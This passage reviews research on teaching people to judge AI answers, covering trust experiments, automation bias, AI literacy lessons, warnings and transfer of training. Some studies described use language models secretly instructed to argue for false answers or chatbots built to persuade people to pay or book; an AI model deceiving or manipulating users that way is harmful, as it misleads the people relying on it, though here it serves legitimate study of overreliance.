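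It is also unclear which part of the course worked. In the fourth season, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of its principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on a comparison class were more accurate, while the political principles had no clear link with accuracy. Forecasts that drew on a review of past mistakes were less accurate, probably because people review their mistakes after something has gone wrong. The forecasters were reporting their own reasoning, and those who said they used comparison classes may have been better forecasters anyway.

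### From forecasts to AI answers

Forecasters eventually learned the outcome of every question in these results, and Moore and colleagues suspect that this feedback helped the training to last. The project can't show whether it did, because all the forecasters, trained or not, saw their scores. AI users often never find out which answers were wrong, so the benefit of training might fade much sooner for them.

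Forecasters also had weeks to gather evidence and produce a probability, while someone reading a chatbot's reply may spend a few seconds deciding whether to use it. If the course worked mainly by helping people assign consistent probabilities to their hunches, much of its benefit could disappear when people can only accept or reject an answer.

Comparison classes should be easier to carry over. Suppose a researcher has checked 40 of an assistant's citations and found 4 wrong. The researcher can start from a 10% chance that the next citation is wrong, then raise the estimate if the topic is obscure or lower it if the source is well known. This works only if someone has checked and recorded the earlier answers, and the record may be out of date as soon as the model changes.

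An employer could also recreate the scoring. Every week, staff might estimate how likely each of 30 AI answers is to be wrong, and an expert would check the answers and publish the scores. If everyone rates the same answers, the expert has no more answers to check for 200 employees than for five.

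## Practising on AI answers and seeing which were wrong

Staff who judge an assistant's answers and then see an expert's verdicts can learn how far to trust the assistant overall, for example that about one in ten of its citations is false. They can also learn which answers to doubt, for example that most of the false citations are to book chapters. Only knowing which answers to doubt can make them better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

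### Learning how far to trust an assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how people respond to an assistant's track record. Participants first answered 30 hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards.

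The advisor was usually a language model with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table gives the share of participants who then switched to the model's answer.

| Experiment | People | Saw the right answer after each conversation | Model always right before | Model right half the time | Model always wrong before |
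|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **Second** | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **Third** | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| **Third** | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| **Fourth** | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The first two experiments ended with a question the participant had been very unsure about. The third assigned feedback at random and ended with the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the model's answer was always wrong. The fourth used confident answers, about half of which were wrong.

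People who were told whether the model's answers were right learned quickly whether to trust it. In the third experiment, 67% of them followed a model that had always been right and 21% followed one that had been wrong four times in a row. Without this feedback, wrong answers did not reduce the model's influence. The figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

But the model's answer at the end of the third experiment was wrong, so everyone who followed it made a mistake. Only 33% of people who had received feedback on a model that had always been right caught its first error, compared with 62% of those without feedback. The gap is 29 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 48, calculated here from the published rates on the assumption of equal groups. These people had learned from the feedback that the model was reliable, which made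 them more likely to accept its one wrong answer. Trusting an assistant with a perfect record may still be sensible, but it doesn't help people notice when the assistant is wrong.

The third experiment can't show whether feedback helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, because the model gave no right answers in the last conversation, so there is no false alarm rate. In the first experiment, the model was right in about half of the last conversations. Participants accepted 82% of its false claims and 76% of its true ones, so after four rounds of feedback they showed no ability to tell the two apart. In the fourth experiment, participants accepted 63% of false claims and 78% of true ones. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and it can't be attributed to practice because there was no comparison group without feedback.

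Prior knowledge seems to have mattered more. Jones and colleagues pooled the disagreements in which the model's record did not indicate whether its new claim was true. Among participants who were 50% sure of their own answer, true claims were only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than false ones. Among those who were 90% sure, the gap was about 17 points, mainly because people who were both right and confident stuck to their answers. Confidence was still a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

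Noticing errors did not make people more wary of the model that made them. In the second experiment, participants without feedback often resisted false claims in the early conversations, where they were confident of their own answers. Yet in the last conversation they followed the always-wrong model as readily as others followed the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback rated the always-wrong model only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still followed it. A trainer who only asks people how much they trust an assistant could miss that they follow it even when they rate it as unreliable.

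Trust in the models also started high. In the fourth experiment, 83% of those who disagreed with the model in the first conversation switched to its answer, before it had any record of accuracy. Feedback therefore had more room to lower trust than to raise it. Human advisors' records made little difference in the same experiment (51% switched after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one). These advisors often knew little about the subject, and poor explanations may have reduced the credit they got for being right.

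The experiments don't show how long the learning lasts, because all the conversations took place in one session. Most participants were undergraduates at one American university, and nobody earned money for right answers. The models were also set up to persuade people of falsehoods, whereas most everyday AI errors are accidental.

### Operators who had seen an aid fail

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested similar practice years before ChatGPT appeared. They had operators supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and suggested repairs. The operators could check its diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings.

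In an early experiment with 24 people, some operators saw a diagnostic aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that it might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that those who had seen the errors later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system any more closely when the aid was silent. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

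Bahner and colleagues then tested practice with missed alarms. Their 23 engineering students spent a four-hour session learning to find faults without the aid. In a second session, they trained with it for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. Everyone was told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid gave no alarm during two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on the faults they had detected.

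The students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 more faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Only warned | Had seen missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings checked per minute before a fault** | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| **Overlooked the first fault the aid missed** | 80% | 18% |
| **Overlooked the second fault the aid missed** | 22% | 18% |
| **Accepted the wrong diagnosis** | About 74% | About 74% |

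Practice with missed alarms taught people to keep watching when the aid was silent, but not to question its diagnoses. Students in both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. The two experiments suggest that people learn to guard against the kind of failure they have seen. A course for chatbot users should therefore include examples of omissions as well as false statements.

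Students who had only heard a warning did almost as well as the others on the second missed alarm, so they seem to have learned the same lesson from the first one on the job. The advantage of the training was that people met their first failure during practice, which matters most where a single missed fault is dangerous. The groups were small, with only about ten people behind each percentage for the missed faults.

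Practice with wrong diagnoses cannot fully explain why 74% of participants accepted the wrong diagnosis here, compared with 21% in the earlier experiment. That 21% was five of 24 people. Even if all five had been among the roughly 12 who only heard a warning, that group's rate would have been 42%, still far below 74%. The experiments must have differed in some other way, such as how easy the wrong diagnosis was to spot.

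Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Manzey and colleagues, who studied the problem further, suggest that some people discount evidence against the aid, while others look at the evidence without taking it in. Trainees may need to practise recognising when readings contradict the aid, as well as checking them.

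*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", but they also suggest that practice can reduce some of the errors.

### Teaching where a model fails

A trainer can also tell people which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Stringham and colleagues describe a method for this that Mozannar and colleagues introduced in 2023. The trainer collects a model's answers to questions with known solutions, and a program looks for patterns among the wrong answers. The trainer turns each pattern into a rule, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable". People then learn the rules and try them on practice questions.

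Mozannar and colleagues found that this training made people more accurate at classifying images with the help of an image-recognition model. They also ran the exam-question experiment described earlier, in which training did not make people's final answers more accurate. It used GPT-3.5, a language model from the early days of ChatGPT. Stringham and colleagues wanted to know whether that model's errors had contained any useful patterns to teach. They judge a pattern by two numbers:

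coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

Suppose a housing office has an expert check 400 of its AI assistant's answers about tenancy rules, and 40 are wrong. Sixty of the answers require counting the days to a deadline, and of those, 24 are wrong and 36 are right. Coverage is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%, and the error ratio is 24 ÷ 36, or 0.67. By checking every answer of this kind, staff would check 15% of the answers and could find 60% of the errors.

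This rule is more useful for deciding which answers to check than which to reject. Staff who rejected every deadline answer would throw out 36 right answers along with the 24 wrong ones, and 16 of the other 340 answers would still be wrong.

Stringham and colleagues looked for school mathematics topics with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one question in three wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who learned to check every answer on that topic would still miss almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors, unless they could spot the others some other way. As models improve, their remaining errors may be too scattered for a few such rules to cover. However, the study used existing topic labels, and grouping the questions differently might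 reveal better rules.

Finding the patterns automatically is also difficult. Stringham and colleagues tested several methods on questions where they already knew the weak topics. Asking a language model to describe what the wrong answers had in common came closest to identifying those topics, and Mozannar and colleagues' method did less well. People in the earlier experiment may therefore have learned inaccurate rules.

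Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. The descriptions helped them detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three areas. Blanchard and colleagues consider this kind of targeted information promising but say the evidence is still limited.

Seeing an AI make errors on one task can also change how much people rely on it for another. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 611 people to predict how much water two imaginary crops needed. Participants had a simple rule for the easy crop but had to learn about the hard one from experience, and they could let an AI make either prediction. When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, people used it less for the easy one, although it was still the best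 forecaster available for that crop. When it made errors on the easy crop, people sometimes used it more for the hard one.

The Berlin students, by contrast, became warier of the aid's alarms but not of its diagnoses. This may be because alarms and diagnoses seemed more like separate tools than two predictions from the same AI did. Either way, trainers who teach people where an AI is weak should also test them on answers outside that area.

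Signs in a model's behaviour can also go out of date. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the models gave up their assigned position in 8% of the conversations where they argued for a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 where they argued for the truth. Pushing back to see whether the model backed down might therefore have helped people detect falsehoods from GPT-4.5, the only model that ever did back down. GPT-5, which replaced it in the last experiment, never did in 702 conversations. This was partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that most often made the model back down, but GPT-5 also seems to have followed its instructions more strictly.

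### A debugging exercise that did not help

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried to teach people when to trust an AI by having them look for faults in its reasoning. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. An AI gave a verdict on each review and highlighted the ten words that most influenced it. Participants made a first judgement alone, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final decision.

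Between two sets of ten reviews, three-quarters of the participants did a debugging exercise with eight more. They corrected the highlighting where it seemed misleading and said whether the AI's verdict was right. After each review, they learned whether the AI had been right and which corrections they had missed. The other participants judged the same number of reviews without feedback. The AI was right 80% of the time in the main task, but He and colleagues set its accuracy to 50% in the exercise.

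| Groups that did the exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Final decisions that were right** | 67% | 63% |
| **Switched to the AI when it was right and they were wrong** | 38% | 30% |
| **Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong** | 64% | 61% |

People became less willing to accept good advice and no better at resisting bad advice. The results looked worst in the group that saw the AI's errors first, where switching to the AI's answer when it was right fell from 43% to 29%, while resistance to its errors barely changed (59% to 61%). He and colleagues warn that a bad first impression can lead people to underuse an AI.

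The exercise clearly failed to help, but it is less certain that it did harm. He et al. found no significant difference in how much reliance changed across the four groups, one of which did not do the exercise. The groups that saw the errors in different orders did not differ significantly from one another either. Some of the decline may have come from fatigue, since the study took an average of 51 minutes.

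The exercise also didn't suit these participants. Before it began, they thought the AI had been right on about 6 of the 10 reviews, when it had been right on 8. They needed to trust it more, but they practised with a version that was wrong half the time. Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people's reliance on an aid more than good experiences did, so a few extra errors may be hard to offset.

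### A worked practice session

No experiment has tested the session described here, but the housing office might use these results to design it. In the expert's check, the assistant got 10% of all answers wrong and 40% of those about deadlines. If the session reproduced the overall rate, trainees would need to judge 80 answers to see eight errors. If half the answers were wrong, 16 would be enough, but trainees might come to expect the same rate at work. The office can deal with this by splitting the session into two parts.

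| | Part one | Part two |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Learning to recognise errors | Getting used to the real error rate |
| **Answers** | 16 | 40 |
| **Wrong answers** | 8 | 4 |
| **Deadline answers** | 8, of which 4 are wrong | 6, of which 2 are wrong |
| **When trainees see the truth** | After each answer | At the end |

Before part one, the trainer tells trainees that half the answers in it are deliberately wrong and that the real error rate is one in ten. Each wrong answer is paired with a right one on the same topic, so trainees can't do well by rejecting every answer about deadlines, for example. The answers appear in random order to avoid opening with a run of errors.

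Trainees should see full chatbot replies and be able to ask questions. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, 42% of people switched after a conversation, but only 17% switched after a one-line statement of the model's answer, so practice on short statements would probably be too easy. Planting known errors in everyday work would be more realistic still, but it is risky because someone might act on one.

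For each answer, the trainee first estimates how likely it is to be wrong and decides whether to accept, reject or check it. The trainer then reveals whether the answer was right. This order records what the trainee thought before hindsight makes the error look obvious. In part one, the trainer gives the verdict immediately, while the trainee still remembers the reasons for the decision. In part two, the trainee works without verdicts, as on the job, and then sees a summary of errors caught and right answers rejected. There is no good evidence on the best delay, so the office could try both.

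Suppose a tenant has 14 days to reply to a letter, not counting the day it arrives. The letter arrives on 3 March, and the assistant gives the deadline as 16 March instead of 17 March. A useful explanation would cover four points:

- **What went wrong:** the assistant counted the day the letter arrived.
- **What might have raised suspicion:** the reply gave a date without saying which day it had counted from.
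- **How to check:** read the notice clause and count the days on a calendar.
- **How common the problem is:** 24 of the 60 deadline answers in the expert's sample were wrong.

Right answers need explanations too. If the assistant correctly says 17 March, the trainer should confirm the count and point out that checking was still worthwhile. A trainee who checks the answer and then accepts it has not raised a false alarm. The trainer should also explain any right answer that many trainees rejected, because otherwise the trainees may remember only the errors.

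Trattner's formula for perceived reliability gives a rough idea of how too many errors in training could affect trainees' estimates. Suppose the trainer says the assistant is 90% reliable, and trainees give that statement as much weight as ten answers. If they treat part one, where 8 of 16 answers are right, as ordinary experience, their estimate falls to (9 + 8) ÷ (10 + 16), or 65%. Part two, where 36 of 40 are right, raises it only to (9 + 8 + 36) ÷ (10 + 16 + 40), or 80%. If they accept that part one was specially selected and ignore its error rate, they finish at (9 + 36) ÷ (10 + 40), or 90%. The trainer should therefore say clearly that half of the answers in part one are wrong on purpose.

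Even someone who is reasonably good at telling right answers from wrong ones can reject too many right answers by being too distrustful. A trainee with a d-prime of 1 who expects half the answers to be wrong, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, will catch 69% of the wrong answers and reject 31% of the right ones, which is the best policy in part one. With the same expectation at work, where only 10 answers in 100 are wrong, the trainee will catch about 7 errors and reject about 28 right answers.

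The trainer can check for this problem at the end by asking trainees how many of the assistant's next 100 answers they expect to be wrong. If the typical guess is 30 instead of 10, the trainees have learned to distrust the assistant too much. The office should then include fewer errors in part one or add correct answers to part two.

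## AI literacy courses and warnings about errors

An expert has to check several hundred answers to prepare the practice session for the housing office. A lesson on how chatbots work takes much less preparation, and a one-line warning that they make mistakes takes almost none. But people who only hear about errors don't find out how well they can spot them, and may just become warier of every answer.

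### What the courses teach

AI literacy courses usually explain how a language model produces text, why it makes mistakes and how to check its answers. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) includes the full text of one such lesson for Estonian secondary school pupils. The lesson explains that ChatGPT writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. After "The dog is", for example, "furry" is likely and "bottle" is not. The model learned these probabilities from text and has no direct contact with the world the text describes.

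The lesson then shows screenshots of mistakes, including one in which ChatGPT described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. It warns that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong, and that it may explain quantum physics correctly and then fail a simple logic problem. Finally, it advises pupils to ask the same question several times in different words, to ask for the reasoning, and to look up facts elsewhere.

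*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests two further topics. One is that a model's explanation of its answer can be inconsistent or misleading. The other is how well the model is likely to perform, described in plain language because few people know what a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means for them.

Knowing how a model works gives people a reason to check its answers but not a way to identify the wrong ones, because next-word prediction produces both right and wrong answers. To improve people's ability to tell the two apart, a course probably has to get them to check more or teach them what to look for.

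### A short lesson that made pupils more suspicious

Puppart and Aru tested their lesson on 36 pupils aged 18 or 19. They randomly assigned 19 to read the whole text, which took 4.3 minutes on average, and 17 to read only an introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The pupils then saw eight mathematical puzzles, each with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Pupils who rejected an answer chose their own from a list. The d-prime values here are calculated from the published averages.

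| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers rejected** | 44% | 51% |
| **Right answers rejected** | 19% | 37% |
| **D-prime** | 0.73 | 0.37 |

False alarms and the catch rate both rose, but only the rise in false alarms was statistically significant. If an assistant is wrong one time in ten, these changes would mean catching less than one extra error per 100 answers and rejecting 16 more right ones. The fall in d-prime could easily be due to chance in such a small sample, but there is no sign of an improvement.

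It is plausible that the lesson simply made pupils more suspicious of ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because general suspicion should have made pupils reject more wrong answers as well. But the share of wrong answers they rejected did rise by 7 points, and the study was so small that the true increase could have been as large as 27.

The test also gave pupils little chance to use what they had learned. They saw a screenshot, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT to try again or explain its answer further. Their main way to check an answer was to solve the puzzle themselves, and few managed that. Across both groups, pupils rejected 69 wrong answers but replaced only 22 of them with the right one, little better than guessing among the four options.

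Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel with a better result, in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that future lessons should teach pupils which tasks a model does reliably, as well as where it fails.

### A workshop for French pupils

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* reports more encouraging results from a longer course, a two-hour workshop with practical exercises. The analysis covers 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at one French school, of whom 76 attended the workshop and 40 did not. The workshop explained how language models write and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and the class discussed common faults in chatbot answers.

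Pupils then worked in small groups. Each group received a task and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, and tried it. They judged the result and, if necessary, rewrote the prompt or continued the conversation. None of these tasks appeared in the later test.

Two days after the workshop, every pupil had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the pupils didn't know this.

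| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted a poor prompt** | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| **Accepted a good prompt** | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| **Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt** | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| **Average score for final answers (out of 20)** | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The clearest change was that trained pupils asked follow-up questions after a poor prompt about twice as often as untrained pupils did. They also rejected more of the poor prompts. They scored higher on telling poor prompts from good ones (d-prime of 0.53, compared with 0.28 for untrained pupils), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

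The researchers also conclude that trained pupils judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Prompt quality affected trained pupils' judgements more than those of untrained pupils. However, the analysis covers only the prompts that pupils accepted. Trained pupils had already rejected more of the poor ones, so the two groups were not judging comparable sets of answers. The paper also describes the result in two ways. The text describes it as the accuracy of pupils' judgements, which could mean that trained pupils mainly got better at recognising good answers. A chart describes it as how often pupils called an answer correct, which would be more direct evidence that they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

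The workshop seems to have reduced the harm from rejecting good prompts. When untrained pupils rejected a good prompt and wrote their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower out of 20 than when they accepted one. Trained pupils scored no lower when they did this, perhaps because they knew what information a prompt had to contain.

The study has serious limits. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so pupils were not individually randomised, and the statistical tests did not allow for differences between classes. The untrained pupils had no substitute lesson. Another 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those trained, attended the workshop but missed the test. The researchers attribute this to end-of-year scheduling, but pupils who attended both sessions may have been more diligent than average, while untrained pupils had to attend only one. Such differences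 between the groups could easily explain a one-point gap in the final scores.

### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

Wrong advice can still mislead people who have taken a much longer course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

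The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half received the model's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
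|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| **First-choice diagnosis correct** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

If these averages cover all six cases and the doctors did equally well on the three with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about twice as large.

Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial measured how wrong advice affected trained doctors, not the effect of training. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or twice as many. The scores also don't show whether the course had made the doctors too wary of good advice.

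A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests that trained doctors do use good advice, though not fully. Some of the 58 doctors were randomly given access to a language model, and they scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

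In the trial described by Sánchez, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by two points, much less than the gain in the Pakistan trial. The difference may not be due to training. Neither trial compared trained with untrained doctors, and the doctors Sánchez describes already scored 74% without the model, so they had less room to improve.

### Playing the part of a model in training

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual lesson with a game called LLMimic. Players take the role of a language model and go through three stages of its training. They first predict the next word in a text, then answer questions by imitating example answers, and finally choose which of two acceptable replies people would prefer. Their score goes up or down with each choice. The game also shows how models can pick up stereotypes and use emotional appeals to persuade people.

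The researchers recruited 313 adults and analysed the results of 274. Of these, 141 played the game and 133 watched a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to a children's charity, give money for no stated cause, or book a particular hotel.

Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the comparison group. If half of the comparison group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the players would have been. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the plausible range for the reduction in odds is 4% to 65%.

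Resisting persuasion is different from catching an error. Players were less likely than the comparison group to pay the chatbot or book the hotel it promoted, but they were also less likely to give to charity, which isn't a mistake. This looks more like general resistance than a better ability to tell which requests to refuse. Fan and colleagues point out that, among people who paid, players gave more to the charity than the comparison group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot that gave no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the people who paid may have differed between the two groups.

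Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the comparison group did, but trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so the game may have worked in some way other than by lowering trust.

### Warnings given just before a task

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an imaginary medical task. Participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had a disease, based on which colour was more common. An AI gave advice on the first 60 samples and was wrong about ten of them, all with the same 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they would keep repeating its mistakes.

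In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people, compared those who saw a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes with those who did not. The third, with 243 people in all, repeated this comparison and added a group that worked without AI.

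The table shows how people responded to wrong advice and to right advice on samples of similar difficulty, where the other colour had the 60% majority. The figures combine the versions of the task, and d-prime is calculated here from the published averages.

| Experiment and message | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: no message** | 71% | 5% | 2.2 |
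| **First: "80% correct"** | 80% | 6% | 2.4 |
| **First: "20% wrong"** | 87% | 7% | 2.6 |
| **Second: no warning** | 71% | 6% | 2.1 |
| **Second: general warning** | 83% | 6% | 2.5 |
| **Third: no warning** | 65% | 3% | 2.3 |
| **Third: general warning** | 68% | 5% | 2.1 |

In the first two experiments, warned people caught more errors and rejected almost no additional correct advice, so the warnings seem to have helped them tell right advice from wrong. In the third, the same general warning made hardly any difference while the AI was on. Across the second and third experiments combined, the general warning appears to have raised the share of errors people caught by about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 16, calculated here from the published averages).

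These samples were easy to judge by eye. In the third experiment, people without AI misjudged only 4% of the samples on which the AI erred, while those who had its advice misjudged about a third. A warning only had to make people look for themselves. The Estonian pupils had to solve a difficult puzzle to know whether to reject an answer, so extra suspicion helped them little.

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The results fall in the order that conclusion predicts, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. The only reliable difference was between the "20% wrong" group and people who received no message, and only in the second half of the samples with advice. By then, people without a message were following the wrong advice more often than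 at the start.

People's estimates of the AI's error rate were a poor guide to how well they resisted its errors. People who received no message estimated that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, which was closest to the true figure of 17%, but they accepted the most wrong advice. People who had read that the AI was "80% correct" estimated that 35% were wrong.

Some people repeated the AI's mistake after the AI had been switched off. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning got 24% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people, because only the unwarned group did reliably worse than those who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably. The second experiment gives stronger evidence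 that the protection lasted within the session, with error rates at this stage of about 14% with a warning and 28% without.

### General and specific warnings

In Vicente and Matute's experiments, a specific error rate had a larger effect than a general warning, but no experiment compared the two directly. The rate was tested on students, and the general warning on people recruited online. A rate gives users a starting estimate of how often the AI is wrong, but it doesn't help them identify which answers to doubt.

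*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) also found that a warning made readers better at recognising text that a language model had made up, without making them more doubtful of genuine content. But warned readers still detected only 32% of minor fabrications and 57% of major ones. A warning can make people look more closely, but they may still not know enough to see what is wrong.

A warning can instead specify when the AI is likely to fail. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied less on wrong advice after reading that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. Such a warning could help people tell correct advice from wrong advice if they can recognise which cases are unfamiliar to the AI. Otherwise, it only gives them another reason to distrust all of the AI's advice.

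Teaching people what to look for can help them tell real images from AI-made ones, although this is a different skill from catching AI errors. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that a brief course on visible flaws made analysts more accurate at identifying real images, whereas earlier training had often made people more sceptical of them. A wrong date in a chatbot's reply may have no visible flaw, so a course on AI errors also has to teach people how to check what they read.

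Permanent disclaimers may have little effect. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found them ineffective even among 52 mostly young, well-educated people who were comfortable with technology. The study relied on participants' own ratings and didn't measure whether they had read the disclaimer. It recommends comparing permanent disclaimers with warnings about particular claims, which would have to be built into the AI tool.

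Warnings can also do harm when the AI deserves trust. Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with a warning about bias. An employer who warns staff about a weakness should therefore check that the current system still has it.

### What a course can reasonably be expected to do

A short course will probably get people to ask more follow-up questions and check more answers, at least soon afterwards. This should help most when a check is quick and gives a clear result, such as looking up a quotation or counting the days to a deadline. It will help much less with a difficult diagnosis or calculation, so for those tasks a course should teach people when to ask an expert.

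The housing office could warn staff that about one AI answer in ten is wrong, but four in ten when the answer involves a deadline, and that they should count the days on a calendar before sending a date to a tenant. This would be more useful than a general message that AI makes mistakes, because staff would know how far to trust most answers, which ones to check first and how to check them.

The office can also test the warning easily by showing it to a random half of its staff and giving everyone the same 40 expert-checked answers. If the warning mainly makes people more suspicious, the office should teach them how to check answers before strengthening the warning.

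## Whether the skill carries over to new tasks, new models and rarer errors

A housing officer who has learned to check the deadlines an AI assistant gives will eventually meet a question the course didn't cover, a new version of the assistant, or a long run of right answers. Psychologists call it transfer when someone applies a skill to something that was not in the training. Transfer ranges from near, where the new case is similar (such as a deadline in another kind of notice), to far, where the case looks different but calls for the same method (such as an AI's count of someone's years of service in a pension estimate).

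Calibration training carried over to some related tasks but not others, and researchers have seldom tested whether the effects of debiasing courses carry over. Older experiments on problem solving help explain why transfer often fails.

### Knowing a method and noticing when to use it

In a classic puzzle, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. In Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), people first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. According to a summary of this line of research by Pedone et al. (2001), about 10% of people solved the puzzle without reading a story, about 30% solved it after reading the general's, and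 roughly another 50% solved it once the researchers hinted that the story might help. *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, a later replication by Bauernschmidt, found that people who read the story but got no hint did no better than people who had never read it.

Most people therefore remembered the method and could apply it, but didn't notice that the puzzle called for it. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, found that reading two stories with the same solution and writing down what they had in common helped people notice. Stating the principle alongside a single story did little.

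In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) tested how far that improvement extended. In one experiment, students tried the puzzle right after reading two stories. In another, they spent half an hour on a questionnaire for a different study before trying the puzzle, and some tried it only a week later.

| What students did | Students | Solved it before a hint | Solved it before or after a hint |
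|---|---|---|---|
| **Read two stories, puzzle straight after** | 19 | 16% | 74% |
| **Compared two stories, puzzle straight after** | 19 | 47% | 68% |
| **Compared two stories, puzzle after 30 minutes** | 35 | 11% | 71% |
| **Compared two stories, puzzle after a week** | 15 | 7% | 47% |

After half an hour of other work, students solved the puzzle unprompted about as often as people who had read no story. Most of those students could still solve it after a hint, so they hadn't forgotten the method. In later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak got more unprompted solutions after a week. They had students compare three stories instead of two and answer detailed questions about what mattered in them, and they reworded the puzzle to stress the feature it shared with the stories.

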